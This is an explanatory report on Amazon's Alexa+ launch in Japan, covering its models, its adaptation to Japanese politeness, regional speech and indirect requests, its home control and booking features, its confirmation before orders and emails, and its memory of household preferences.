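Engadget's *Amazon's generative AI vision for Alexa is appealing, but unproven* lists Amazon's knowledge graphs, reliable websites and partner publications as the sources for Alexa+'s answers. A knowledge graph is a database of facts and the connections between them, such as which actors appear in a film. In the United States, the partners include the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post and more than 200 other outlets. For Japan, Amazon names only the news agency Kyodo News, as an example. It hasn't published a full list or said whether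 Alexa+ always tells the listener where news comes from.

Grounding reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. The software may retrieve an old article or one about another person with the same name, and the model may summarize a correct article badly. Rausch told Engadget that Amazon was working hard to ground Alexa+ in knowledge, but conceded that "every piece of software makes mistakes".

The same principle applies to the home. Tran gave the example of a household with five speakers and a model that invents 67. The model can choose from the real speakers if the software includes an up-to-date list of them with each music request.

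### Reliability, personality and safety

Daniel Rausch recalled in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* that comedy writers built up a database of jokes and replies for the earlier Alexa. They also had to prepare responses to marriage proposals, which more than a million people had made by 2017. With Alexa+, a model composes the reply, and Amazon can influence it only through training and instructions.

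As the engineers made Alexa+ faster and more accurate, it also became more robotic. They then deliberately allowed more variation in its responses. Tran gave the example of a customer saying "Alexa, I'm bored". Alexa+ might offer to play music, return to an earlier conversation about travel or tell a joke, and customers may enjoy not knowing which. But a request to turn on the lights should always have the same result.

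"It's getting hot" falls between the two. It may be a request for cooler air or just a comment about the weather, and a person who has opened a window may not want the air conditioner on. One solution is to offer an action before taking it, which avoids an unwanted action but requires the person to speak again. In the Tokyo dialogue, for example, when Mai Maruyama said she wanted to get up early, Alexa+ suggested a morning routine with gradually brightening lights, air conditioning and music. Amazon hasn't explained how Alexa+ decides whether to ask or act.

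Alexa+'s personality can also affect its factual answers. Tran said that Alexa+ might make fun of the New York Yankees baseball team when talking to a fan of the rival Boston Red Sox. The score should come from the retrieved information, though the model can add the joke. The engineers had to balance giving an answer with embellishing it.

Amazon instructs the model in its prompt to behave safely and uses separate filters to check the model's input and output. Tran said the team did not trust either the input or the output to be safe without these checks. Amazon hasn't published the filters' rules or error rates. A filter for dangerous or offensive content is unlikely to catch Alexa+ choosing the wrong room, since an instruction to cool the bedroom is harmless in itself.

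### Which models Alexa+ uses

Alexa+ uses several LLMs, including Nova, which Amazon developed, and Claude, from the American AI company Anthropic. Amazon accesses them through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several companies. In 2026, Rausch said that Alexa+ used over 70 models and that Amazon trained and tuned them differently for different tasks.

Rausch did not say how many of the 70 are LLMs. According to Kazuya, Alexa+ also uses simpler machine learning models, which are cheaper and faster for some tasks. "Alexa, stop" doesn't need an LLM. Tran said a specialized model could also answer questions about a child's school timetable that a parent had sent as a PDF. An LLM could do this too, but would have to process the document as part of its prompt.

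Having many models lets Amazon balance accuracy, speed and cost for each task. The engineers can also replace one model with another while the service is running. They first needed this flexibility because the available models were not good enough, and they kept it in the finished product. But the system now has to choose a model as well as an expert and an API. Running every model on every request and taking the best answer would use a great deal of computing power. Tran said Amazon uses a combination of methods.

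It is hard to find out which model handles a particular request. Rausch told TechRadar that Amazon always starts with its own technology, but did not say when it uses Claude. In Kowatek's *Rebuilding Alexa*, Rausch said that even he could not tell which model had produced a given response.

Amazon has disclosed even less about Japan. Its launch page describes some of how it adapted Alexa+ to the language and culture, but doesn't name any models. Amazon hasn't said whether Japanese requests go to the same mixture of Nova, Claude and other models as American ones, or how accurate and fast the Japanese service is. Amazon can switch models without changing the device, so the models used in Japan may be different by the time Early Access ends.

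## How Alexa+ was adapted to Japanese

Japanese speakers often leave out words that English requires, such as "I" and "you", and choose verb forms based on whom they are talking to. Alexa+ has to infer the omitted words and answer in a suitable tone. At the Tokyo event, Visconti called the many levels of politeness one of the hardest problems for the developers, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*.

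Visconti said that a team in Japan works on this every day and refined the service with customers in a test programme. Amazon now advertises the assistant as "genuinely Japanese", much as its *Ready to meet the new Alexa?* presents the British version as "genuinely British". The company has given examples of the problems but no test results for Japanese.

### Three meanings of "daijobu"

Amazon points out on its launch page that *daijobu* can mean "I'm fine", "yes, please" or "no, thank you". For example, someone might say "It's getting hot" and then answer "Daijobu" when Alexa+ asks about turning on the air conditioner.

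| Reading | What the person means | What Alexa+ should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm fine" | The heat isn't bothering me | Leave everything off and drop the subject |
| "Yes, please" | Go ahead and turn it on | Start the air conditioner |
| "No, thank you" | I'm hot, but I don't want the air conditioner | Leave it off and perhaps offer the fan |

The wording of the question often shows whether daijobu means yes or no. After an offer, such as *tsukemashō ka* ("Shall I turn it on?"), it is usually a polite refusal. After a request for permission, such as *tsukete mo ii desu ka* ("May I turn it on?"), it usually means yes. Tone of voice also helps, but it is lost if the speech recognition software passes on only the words. Amazon hasn't said whether Alexa+ takes tone into account in Japanese.

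Alexa+ could also ask the user what they meant. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents in smart homes, instructs models to act at once if the context allows only one reading, and to ask one clarifying question if several are reasonable. A second question about an air conditioner may be more annoying than a wrong guess, but if Alexa+ has just offered to order something, a wrong guess could lead to an unwanted purchase.

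### Requests made by hint

"Reading the air" (*kuki wo yomu*) is a Japanese expression for understanding what someone means but hasn't said. *NARU* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a host who offers a guest another cup of coffee. In some situations this is a polite way of ending the visit, and a guest who takes the offer literally will stay too long.

Most hints to a voice assistant are simpler, but the software still has to match them to something it can do. *ARTA* (2021) describes a Japanese collection of such hints. The researchers listed actions available to an assistant and asked people recruited online to write what a user might say before each one. In one example, the assistant offers to open the camera app and then opens it. Starting with the actions ensured that every hint had a response the software could carry out. The researchers noted that even people find it hard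 to always respond thoughtfully to vague requests.

A hint may also leave out the person it concerns. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, notes that Japanese speakers often omit subjects and objects, and that translation systems often fill them in incorrectly. If a parent says *ashita rokuji ni okiru* ("getting up at six tomorrow"), the sentence could refer to the parent, a child or the whole family. A person in the room would probably know who is meant, but to avoid setting the alarm in the wrong bedroom, Alexa+ has to find out from the calendar or the conversation.

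### Keigo and the words for "you"

Keigo is the Japanese system of polite and honorific speech. Braun (2026), in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models*, divides it into respectful, humble and polite forms. For some common verbs, the speaker has to choose a different word altogether:

| Level | "To eat" | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | *taberu* | With family and close friends |
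| Polite (*teineigo*) | *tabemasu* | With strangers, colleagues and customers |
| Respectful (*sonkeigo*) | *meshiagarimasu* | For the actions of a customer or superior |
| Humble (*kenjōgo*) | *itadakimasu* | For the speaker's own actions, to show respect to someone else |

If an assistant uses the humble verb to ask the user about dinner, it lowers the user instead of showing respect. The respectful verb is grammatically correct, but it can sound too formal in a family kitchen, like something a hotel receptionist would say.

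The right level also depends on who the sentence is about. In a demonstration that CoRRiENTE saw in Tokyo, Alexa+ drafted an email to say that a child would miss a lesson. If the child is a girl, Alexa+ should call her *musume-san* when talking to the parent, because *-san* shows respect for someone else's daughter. In the email, it should use *musume*, because the parent is writing to an outsider about their own family.

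English speakers say "you" to everyone, but Amazon lists three Japanese equivalents, *anata*, *kimi* and *omae*, which differ in politeness and nuance. *Anata* is fairly neutral but can sound cold or presumptuous, especially to a superior. People mostly say *kimi* to someone younger, junior or close to them. *Omae* is rough, and while it is acceptable between some close friends, it is insulting to a stranger. The safest choice is usually the person's name with *-san*, or no word at all.

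On stage, Alexa+ called Maruyama "Mai-san", but it used *anata* when it introduced itself to the audience, in a sentence about making "your everyday life" more enjoyable and convenient. Japanese advertisements often address an unknown audience this way, but the word would sound odd if Alexa+ said it to an elderly user.

Alexa+ mostly used the polite *desu* and *masu* endings in the dialogue, softened with the friendly particles *ne* and *yo*. This fits Visconti's description of a style that is neither too casual nor too stiff. Amazon is more cautious about higher levels of politeness, saying on its launch page that Alexa+ recognizes the difference between casual and formal speech but "is learning when and how to use keigo".

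### The methods Amazon names

Amazon says that its engineers, linguists and speech scientists worked with local teams and used techniques such as reinforcement learning, accent-neutral speech representations and regional embeddings to understand "global customers". Since this aim isn't specific to Japan, some of the techniques may have mattered more in other countries. Amazon doesn't explain which problem each technique was meant to solve in Japanese.

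#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. If Alexa+ offers to turn on the air conditioner and the user answers "daijobu", leaving it off would normally score higher than switching it on. If Alexa+ instead asks for permission to turn it on, switching it on would score higher. After many such examples, the model should rely more on the preceding question when interpreting the word.

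The method works only as well as the scoring, and Amazon hasn't said who or what scores the Japanese responses. AI models can score them cheaply, but they may misjudge politeness. *LoCar* (2026) examined this problem for in-car assistants in Korean, which also marks politeness in its verb endings. AI judges often confused two neighbouring politeness levels and agreed with human judges only 69 percent of the time. When a simple program also checked the endings, agreement rose to 94 percent. A similar check could work for Japanese, but it would show only whether Alexa+ used the intended level, and someone would still have to decide which level suits the listener.

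#### Accent-neutral speech representations

Speech software converts sound into lists of numbers called representations. In an accent-neutral representation, the numbers for a word are similar whether the speaker comes from Tokyo, Osaka or Aomori, so the software can recognize the word more easily.

In Japanese, this can remove information that distinguishes words. *Hashi* means "chopsticks" in Tokyo if the first syllable is higher, and "bridge" if the second is. In Osaka it is the other way round. Software built for Tokyo pitch may therefore confuse the two words when an Osaka speaker uses them, but software that ignores pitch has to rely on the rest of the sentence to tell them apart.

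*AccentDB* (2020), a study of English speech with no stated connection to Alexa+, shows one way to neutralize accents. The researchers trained a single model to convert between accents, putting a label for the desired accent in front of each recording. This removed the need to identify the speaker's accent first. It also avoided training a separate model for each direction of conversion, which would take *n* × (*n* − 1) models for *n* accents, or 12 models for four accents.

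#### Regional embeddings

An embedding is also a list of numbers, but here it would presumably represent a region. A simple label only distinguishes Osaka from Tokyo, while an embedding can also be trained to reflect how similar two regions are, so that what the model learns about Osaka helps it with neighbouring Kobe.

The verb *naosu* shows why this could be useful. In standard Japanese it means "repair", but in Osaka and much of western Japan it can also mean "put away". Someone in Osaka who asks for a reminder in April to *naosu* the heater probably wants to put it away. A regional embedding could make that interpretation more likely. But if Amazon took the region from the customer's address, an Osaka family that had moved to Tokyo would get the wrong embedding. Amazon hasn't said how it determines the region, or whether it uses the embeddings to understand speech, to produce it or both.

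#### Research on Alexa's voice

Amazon has published more about how its assistants speak. When Alexa began working in both American English and American Spanish in 2019, Amazon used a different performer for each language, and customers felt they were talking to two people. Researchers later gave a native Spanish accent to a voice based only on English recordings, according to Amazon Web Services' *English-language Alexa voice learns to speak Spanish*. Amazon Science's *Alexa's text-to-speech research at Interspeech 2022* presents further work on transferring accents, speech melody and speaker identity.

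In such transfers, the original speaker's accent can carry over into the new language, so an English-based voice might speak Japanese with an American accent. Amazon Science's *Improving quality and robustness in LLM-based text-to-speech systems* calls this problem accent leakage and describes a remedy that involves creating additional training data for each locale.

*Accent Vector* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside Amazon, describes a way to adjust the accent of synthetic speech. The researchers trained a speech model further on another language, calculated how this changed the model, and used that change to control the accent. Applying half the change gives a lighter accent, and combining the changes from two languages gives a mixed one. The paper shows that software can adjust an accent separately from the rest of a voice, but it isn't evidence that Amazon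 uses this method.

The Japanese voice evidently needed some work. In Tokyo, Amazon quoted a tester who had found its intonation slightly odd at first but noticed that it later improved.

### What Amazon learned in Mexico

The Mexican version was the first Alexa+ in a language other than English. In an article about its launch, Amazon describes specific faults and how its staff responded, but gives no error rates. Amazon has not given a similar account for Japan.

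One fault was that Alexa+ might answer in English when a customer asked in Spanish for a song with an English title, such as Bruce Springsteen's "Dancing in the Dark", because most of the words in the request were English. Megan Ganji, the head of applied science for Alexa's international business, explained that most models learn from data in which English is very common. Amazon added training data in Spanish, Italian and other languages and used reinforcement learning to teach the models to take the right action in each language. Amazon says this also made Alexa+ more accurate at making bookings, buying things and controlling devices.

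Japanese requests could easily cause the same problem. In *"Dancing in the Dark" kakete* ("Play 'Dancing in the Dark'"), only the last word is Japanese. Japanese speakers also pronounce English titles with Japanese sounds, so the software has to recognize the title as well as choose the language of the reply.

Amazon also had to correct the tone of Alexa+. Tom Butler, a scientist who works on Amazon's multilingual models, recalled feedback that the Mexican version sounded unnaturally stiff. The engineers made it less formal, friendlier and more upbeat. They wanted it to use Mexican expressions such as *órale*, but not in every response. They also found that the Canadian version mentioned moose too often.

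Amazon says the Japanese Alexa+ adapts its greetings to the seasons and converses "as if it grew up in Japan". An assistant for Japan could easily mention cherry blossom too often to sound that way, since people who grew up there don't bring up seasonal customs in every conversation.

Amazon says the Japanese voice is new, more natural and more expressive, but hasn't described how it was made in as much detail as the three voices offered in Mexico. For those, it looked for performers with a suitable local accent and personality, recorded them in conversation, and trained its AI models to speak from the recordings.

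#### How improving one country can harm another

Amazon builds its several country-specific Alexa models on shared foundation models, which are large and general. This saves work, because an improvement in one country can help elsewhere. But training a shared model for one language could also make it worse at another, because training changes the numbers inside the model and many of the same numbers are used for every language.

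Ganji said her team probably spent most of its time adjusting the models, and had to do so without "washing out" improvements for other languages and countries. Making Alexa+ warmer for Mexicans, for example, should not make it less formal where customers expect formality.

If Amazon rewards a shared model for friendly, informal Spanish in Mexico, the model may also become more casual in Japanese and use plain verb forms with people who expect polite ones. More training on formal Japanese could correct this but make the Mexican version stiff again. Separate adjustments for each country reduce the problem, but Amazon would still need to retest the other countries' versions after changing the shared model. It hasn't published results from such tests, so it is unclear whether the Japanese version has affected the others or been affected by them.

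### Osaka or Hiroshima?

Amazon's best-known demonstration of cultural knowledge in Tokyo was about okonomiyaki, a savoury pancake that Osaka and Hiroshima make differently. People from both places are proud of their own version.

Maruyama first asked Alexa+ for something that only Japanese people would understand. It named "reading the air" and explained that daijobu can mean "OK" or "no, thank you". When Maruyama asked what it liked about Japan, it chose the food and mentioned the regional styles of okonomiyaki. Maruyama then asked whether it preferred the Osaka or the Hiroshima style.

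Alexa+ replied that it was hard to choose. It said that cooks in Osaka mix the ingredients into the batter, which makes the pancake light and fluffy. Cooks in Hiroshima layer the batter, cabbage and noodles, so the pancake is more filling and tastes like both okonomiyaki and fried noodles. For that reason, Alexa+ said it would probably choose Hiroshima's. This pleased Maruyama, who comes from Hiroshima.

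The near-transcript doesn't establish CoRRiENTE's claim that Alexa+ chose Hiroshima out of consideration for Maruyama's home town, since Maruyama mentioned coming from Hiroshima in this conversation only after hearing the answer. Alexa+ may already have had that information, as it had Maruyama's first name, or it may have chosen Hiroshima because that dish is more elaborate. Even a random choice between the two styles would have pleased Maruyama half the time.

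In the dialogue, Alexa+ followed the conversation over several turns, described both dishes correctly and expressed a mild preference in natural Japanese. The dialogue doesn't show whether Alexa+ can read the air, which someone could test by asking the same question many times from accounts with different home towns and comparing the answers.

The explanation of *daijobu* is also weak evidence, because an LLM can learn both meanings from its training data. Choosing the right one when a tired person mumbles the word is harder. Alexa+ did use the word naturally when Maruyama admitted to being nervous, replying *Mai-san nara daijobu desu yo*, roughly "You'll be fine, Mai".

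### Tests of other language models

None of the following studies tested Alexa+. They show where LLMs have had difficulty with Japanese politeness and indirect speech. Amazon may have solved some of these problems, and Alexa+ may have others.

#### Polite emails

Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, tested how well OpenAI's GPT-4.5 translated work emails from English into Japanese. The model translated five emails from an employee to a supervisor: a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a message of thanks. Each was translated with three prompts. The first contained only a request for a translation. The second also specified that the reader was a Japanese supervisor and that the tone should be suitably polite. The third added detailed rules of Japanese business etiquette.

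With the simple prompt, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added *-san* or *-sama*, although a Japanese employee would normally use the family name. With the second prompt it switched to family names, and with the third it also used job titles. With every prompt, it left out nearly all the words for "I" and "you". But even the detailed rules did not make the emails consistently less direct.

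Fifty native speakers then rated all 15 translations for politeness, directness and formality on a scale from 1 to 7. The simple prompt scored 5.52 on average, the second 5.72 and the third 5.83. Both longer prompts scored significantly higher than the simple one, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the total improvement came from naming the reader and asking for a polite tone.

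This is encouraging for Amazon, because it can tell Alexa+ who it is talking to without retraining the model. Detailed rules may be less worthwhile, since Amazon's engineers found that unnecessary instructions made Alexa+ less accurate. But the raters had no emails by Japanese writers for comparison. A model that writes good business emails may also still sound wrong in casual conversation at home.

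#### Indirect speech

Braun wrote 224 test items on honorifics, missing subjects, the distinction between one's own group and outsiders, and indirect refusals. Braun tested only TinySwallow-1.5B, a model far smaller than leading LLMs. On the 56 refusal items, it preferred the appropriate answer zero times in one version of the situation and once in the other. Braun attributes this partly to the test, because the polite refusals were longer than the blunt ones. The figures also contradict Braun's report that the model's preference changed with the situation in 43 percent of these items, so the study is weak evidence of how well LLMs understand polite refusals.

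Huang and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,481 multiple-choice questions about 155 long Japanese videos. About half the questions were about culture, including reading the air, the short sounds listeners make, such as "uh-huh", and what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the questions and answers, and 68 native speakers checked and corrected them in two rounds.

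On the 148 questions about subtext, where guessing would give 25 percent, Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 57.4 percent and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.6 percent. Subtext was difficult even for Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best overall score, 76.2 percent. Showing the models more frames from each video improved their understanding of the plot much more than of culture, which suggests they often had the relevant scene but misinterpreted it.

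The result is very different when the models answer in their own words. Huang and colleagues converted 500 of the questions to this format and measured how many facts from the correct answer each response contained. Gemini 3 Flash included 93 percent of the facts for subtext, its best result in any category. But this method gives credit for partly correct answers, and the questions often describe the scene before asking what it means. An assistant that hears "daijobu" has neither advantage, because it has to interpret the situation itself and then either turn on the air conditioner or leave it off.

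## Home control, errands and bookings in Japan

Alexa+ can act only through the appliances and services that a household has connected to it. In Japan, these include home appliances, calendars, email, music, video and Amazon's shop. Restaurant bookings, food delivery and tickets are not yet available, but Amazon says partners for these are "planned to roll out over time".

### Available and planned functions

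The table follows 日本時事新聞's summary of Amazon's Japanese press release and adds what Amazon presented in Tokyo on 28 October. "Available" means that Amazon offers the function to Early Access customers, regardless of how well it works.

| Function | Status at launch | Presented in Tokyo | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling lights, air conditioners and other appliances | Available | Demonstrated | Compatible appliances or a smart remote |
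| Making and changing routines by voice | Available | Demonstrated | The same, for routines that use appliances |
| Reading documents and entering dates in a calendar | Available | Demonstrated | Upload through the Alexa app |
| Writing and sending emails | Available | Demonstrated | Presumably a connected email account |
| Shopping on Amazon | Available | Adding an item to the cart | Amazon account |
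| Finding and playing music and video | Available | Searches demonstrated | Some content needs a subscription |
| Recipes from Delish Kitchen | Probably available | Named on stage | None given |
| Restaurant bookings through Tabelog | Planned, no date | Two bookings demonstrated | Not announced |
| Meals, groceries and household goods from Uber Eats | Planned, no date | Named on stage | Not announced |
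| Meals from Demae-can | Planned, no date | Named on stage | Not announced |
| Tickets from Ticket Pia | Planned, no date | Named on stage | Not announced |

Amazon does not appear to have started any of the four planned services since the launch, but customers could easily think otherwise. *Amazonが生成AI搭載の「Alexa+」を日本で提供開始、月額3000円でプライム会員は追加料金なし* (小島, 2026), a summary published four days after the launch, lists all four as services that Alexa+ links with, as though the links already worked.

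Delish Kitchen, a Japanese cooking video service, was probably available at launch, though the sources conflict. According to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, Gianmaria Visconti named it on stage with the four planned services and said Alexa+ would support them all in turn. The press release marks only the other four as planned. It lists Delish Kitchen separately, alongside Amazon Music and Spotify, and describes users naming the ingredients in their fridge and getting recipes that use them. Amazon's English page also leaves Delish Kitchen out of the planned services. A written announcement is better evidence than one item in a spoken list.

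Alexa+ could suggest recipes before then. One of Amazon's testers asked for a dish with chicken, aubergine, green peppers and tinned tomatoes, and was pleased that the suggestions took personal tastes into account. In the mock kitchen in Tokyo, CoRRiENTE watched Alexa+ propose a recipe for chicken, spinach and eggs. Neither account says whether the recipes came from Delish Kitchen. Amazon also suggested holding a seasoning up to the camera to ask whether it suits the dish.

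Customers can search for music and video without knowing the title, using a description such as "a suspense drama starring Hidetoshi Nishijima" or "the theme song of *The Apothecary Diaries*", or a few half-remembered lyrics. Whether a household can watch a film it finds depends on its subscriptions.

### Controlling appliances by voice

Amazon's Japanese examples of home control include "It's dark", which should turn on the light in the room where the speaker is, and "It's a bit cold", which should adjust the heating. The second is harder in Japan because one air conditioner often does both the heating and the cooling. In January the person probably wants more heat, but in August the remark usually means that the cooling is too strong, and Alexa+ should raise the target temperature or switch the air conditioner off.

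Customers can also control several devices in one sentence. The tester who asked Alexa+ to lower the air conditioner and turn on a fan liked giving both instructions at once, and said it felt more like a conversation than before. The reply matters more with a combined request, because if the air conditioner responds but the fan is offline, "done" is wrong and the user may not notice for some time.

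#### Routines made by voice

With the earlier Alexa, customers had to build routines in the phone app. They can now create and edit them by speaking, according to CoRRiENTE. For the "tidy up" routine that Amazon demonstrated, a user could give the trigger phrase and all the actions in one sentence, and later ask Alexa+ to add the air conditioner.

Creating routines from a description is probably one of the more dependable uses of an LLM in the home, because the model interprets the description only when the user creates the routine, and conventional software can then repeat the saved actions. But the software will also repeat any mistake in the routine. If a parent asks for the lights to come on at six "in the morning" but means only school days, Alexa+ may save a routine that also runs on Sundays.

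#### Compatible appliances and smart remotes

To control an ordinary lamp or air conditioner with Alexa+, customers first have to buy and set up compatible products, such as those from SwitchBot or Panasonic. A smart remote can control an older appliance, but it usually has to be in the same room because infrared doesn't pass through walls.

A smart remote's record of an appliance's state may also be wrong. Many televisions and ceiling lights use one signal for both on and off. If someone has already turned on the light by hand, an instruction to turn it on can switch it off.

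Japanese customers apparently leave many of their connected appliances unused much of the time. The year's 2.6 billion smart home actions, spread across 15 million connected devices, average about 173 per device, or roughly one every two days. The true average may be somewhat higher, because customers probably connected some of the devices during the year. Even so, Alexa+ has room to do more with equipment people already own.

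#### The Smart Home AI Toolkit

Amazon also offers appliance makers a set of developer tools called the Smart Home AI Toolkit, which 日本時事新聞 says is meant to make it easier to connect their products to Alexa+. Customers don't install it and will benefit only if manufacturers use it, and the newspaper names none that have.

With a direct connection, appliances could send information back to Alexa+, whereas a smart remote only sends signals to them. A washing machine could report that it has finished, for example, or an air conditioner that its filter needs cleaning. Appliances could also confirm that they have carried out an instruction, so Alexa+ would not have to assume that it had worked.

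### From a school notice to an email

Japanese schools still send home many notices on paper, and Amazon's most elaborate demonstration used one. In CoRRiENTE's account of the demonstration, a parent photographs the notice with the phone app, and Alexa+ picks out the dates, times and costs and enters the event in the calendar. It then finds that the event clashes with one of the child's lessons. When the parent asks, Alexa+ writes an email saying the child will be absent, recognizes the parent by voice and sends the message from the parent's account.

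The mistakes in this table are hypothetical, and no report from the event mentions any of them.

| Step | Possible mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | A fold or shadow hides a line | A date or cost is missing |
| Extraction | Alexa+ takes a payment deadline for the date of the event | The event is on the wrong day |
| Calendar entry | Alexa+ confuses two children | The wrong child appears to be busy |
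| Search for clashes | Alexa+ overlooks a lesson | Nobody tells the teacher |
| Draft | The email gives the wrong date | The teacher expects the child on the wrong day |
| Sending | Alexa+ chooses the wrong address | A stranger learns where the child will be |

An early mistake can do more damage than a late one. Suppose a notice announces an excursion on Wednesday 25 November and asks for 1,500 yen by Wednesday 18 November, and the child has a swimming lesson every Wednesday. If Alexa+ confuses the two dates, it will find a clash on the 18th and offer to cancel a lesson the child could have attended. The child will then miss the lesson on the 25th without anyone having cancelled it. Checking the dates against the days of the week would not reveal the error, because both are Wednesdays.

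The parent can correct the calendar at any time but cannot reliably take back an email, so the best time to check the email against the original notice is just before sending it. Checking only that the email is polite and names the right child would miss the wrong date.

A clash that Alexa+ misses is harder for the parent to catch than one it reports by mistake. A mistaken report may alert the parent that something is wrong, but when Alexa+ reports nothing, the parent has no email to check.

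A tester uploaded a school trip schedule and found the dates in the calendar, which is some evidence from outside the demonstration for the first half of the sequence. The evidence for the search for clashes and the email comes from Amazon's presentation. Visconti gave a similar example there, in which Alexa+ notices that a meeting with a teacher overlaps with a school event and writes a message about it.

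### Restaurant bookings shown before their release

Amazon demonstrated two restaurant bookings in Tokyo, although it lists booking as a planned function. In the stage dialogue, Mai Maruyama asked for a table for four at a favourite restaurant at 7 p.m. on 20 November. Alexa+ found one at "Alexa Sushi", a restaurant Amazon presumably invented. After Maruyama agreed to the booking, Alexa+ confirmed it and added it to the calendar.

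The other booking was part of a day out with a nephew who wanted to see a rocket. Alexa+ suggested the National Museum of Nature and Science in Ueno, then booked a *yakiniku* (grilled meat) restaurant in the same district and added the reservation to the calendar too.

Customers who gained access the next day could not make either booking through the planned service from Tabelog, a large Japanese restaurant guide. The demonstrations show the kind of conversation Amazon intends, but they are weak evidence that the Tabelog connection was ready, because Amazon could have used a test version or prepared responses.

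Amazon already offers restaurant bookings outside Japan, through OpenTable in the United Kingdom and TheFork in Spain. *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*, a general Amazon help page, explains that customers link their account with the booking service and ask for, for example, dinner for two tonight. Alexa+ may ask about the type of food, time and area, and suggests other restaurants if the first choice is full.

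The Japanese service will probably work in a similar way, but it will need to account for local booking terms. Some restaurants in Japan accept online bookings only for a set menu, or charge for late cancellations. If Alexa+ asks "Shall I book it?" without mentioning these terms, the customer may unknowingly agree to them.

#### What American food orders suggest about Japan

The American service suggests what to expect from Uber Eats in Japan. Android Authority's *Alexa Plus is ready for your laziest night in* (2026) reported on 31 March that subscribers could now order by voice from Uber Eats and Grubhub, another delivery company. This was thirteen months after Amazon announced Alexa+ and nearly eight weeks after its general release in the United States. If Japan's partner services take as long, some may arrive only after customers without Prime have to start paying.

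In the United States, food delivery ordering through Alexa+ at first worked only on Echo Show displays above a certain size. Engadget's *Amazon adds dynamic food delivery ordering to Alexa+* adds that customers must connect their delivery account, and that Alexa+ matches a general request to the most similar item on the menu. If Amazon sets the same screen-size requirement in Japan, neither the new Echo Dot nor the Echo Time, which has a small screen, will support ordering.

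The screen also helps customers catch mistakes. They can see the cart change as they speak and get a full summary of the order before paying, according to Shopifreaks' *Alexa+ Can Now Order Food Delivery From Grubhub and Uber Eats* (2026). Someone who asks for "a cola" can see which size Alexa+ has chosen. If Alexa+ read a family's dinner order aloud, it would take much longer than checking the screen, and people would probably stop listening.

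Customers can also ask for changes to a dish, such as leaving out an ingredient, but Amazon's *About Food Ordering with Alexa+* says the restaurant decides whether to make them. Customers with allergies therefore may not be able to rely on Alexa+ accepting the request.

### Alexa for Shopping

On 12 November, two weeks after the launch, Amazon renamed its AI shopping assistant in Japan from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping and made it part of Alexa. CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新* (2026) explains that anyone with an Amazon account can use it free in the shopping app or on Amazon.co.jp, without Prime or an Echo. The name is easy to confuse with Alexa+, but people still waiting for an Alexa+ invitation can already use Alexa for Shopping.

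Customers can describe what they want in ordinary sentences, such as a birthday present for a child of a given age, within a set budget and by a certain day. They can compare products and see how a price has changed over the past 30 or 90 days. If they ask for their usual coffee, detergent or pet food, the assistant finds it in their past orders and puts it in the cart. After a purchase, it can track the delivery or help with a return.

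Amazon's general description of Alexa for Shopping mentions up to a full year of price history and the automation of routine purchases. CoRRiENTE's account of the Japanese version describes only the shorter price history and help with filling the cart. The difference in purchasing is more important, because a customer still has to pay for a cart that Alexa helped fill, but may approve automated purchases of pet food just once, months before a particular bag arrives.

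### Confirmation before orders and emails

日本時事新聞 raises the concern that the more of these tasks an assistant does for people, the fewer chances they have to check it. Amazon says in its press release that Alexa+ confirms with the customer before placing an order. The newspaper argues that people's trust will depend on how consistently Alexa+ does this.

The stage dialogue fits this promise. When Maruyama asked Alexa+ to put the second of several raincoats in the cart, it did so at once, which was reasonable because nobody had bought anything yet. It asked for confirmation before booking the restaurant. If Alexa+ asked every time it switched on a lamp or added an item to the cart, people would soon say yes without listening, and asking would no longer protect them when it mattered.

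The wording of the question also matters. "Shall I order it?" lets the customer stop a purchase but not notice a mistake, while a question that includes the product, quantity, price and delivery address lets them do both. This is especially important when Alexa+ brings up the purchase itself. Visconti said that as New Year approaches, Alexa+ will anticipate the preparation of *osechi*, the traditional boxed dishes, explain what each one means and help with recipes or an order. A customer who has only been talking about what the dishes mean should not end up ordering them by mistake.

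Amazon's promise covers orders, but it is unclear whether emails get the same check. 日本時事新聞 points out that the announcement doesn't show whether users can read a message to a school before Alexa+ sends it. In the demonstration CoRRiENTE describes, the parent asked for the email and Alexa+ identified the parent by voice, but this doesn't show that the parent approved the text.

The newspaper compares the problem with a Japanese government proposal that would require officials to confirm an AI agent's irreversible actions, such as money transfers. An absence email is far less serious but just as hard to undo. Until Amazon explains how the function works, the safest approach is to ask only for a draft, compare it with the school's notice, and then tell Alexa+ to send it.

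## What Alexa+ remembers, whom it recognizes and what it records

Alexa+ uses information stored on Amazon's servers to remember a family's tastes and recognize who is speaking. A household that wants a more personal assistant therefore has to let Amazon store more information about the household.

Amazon explains how it handles this information in *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* and *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, both written for American customers. The main features are the same in Japan. 日本時事新聞 confirms that Alexa+ recognizes family members there by voice and camera, and that customers can check what it heard and change how long Amazon keeps recordings.

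The details may differ in Japan, because Amazon's customer terms vary by country. The US *Alexa Terms of Use*, last updated in May 2026, is an agreement with Amazon.com Services LLC. The British version names a different company, Amazon Media EU, and has a different date. The American rules therefore give Japanese customers an idea of what to expect but don't set out their rights.

### How a disliked food changes a recipe

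In the Tokyo stage dialogue, Mai Maruyama said that Kaoru and Tsubasa were coming to dinner and asked for ideas. Alexa+ replied that Kaoru likes comforting home cooking and Tsubasa loves meat, and suggested *shōgayaki*, pork fried with ginger. *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* reports a similar example from Visconti, in which Alexa+ remembers that someone is cutting down on carbohydrates and suggests suitable dishes.

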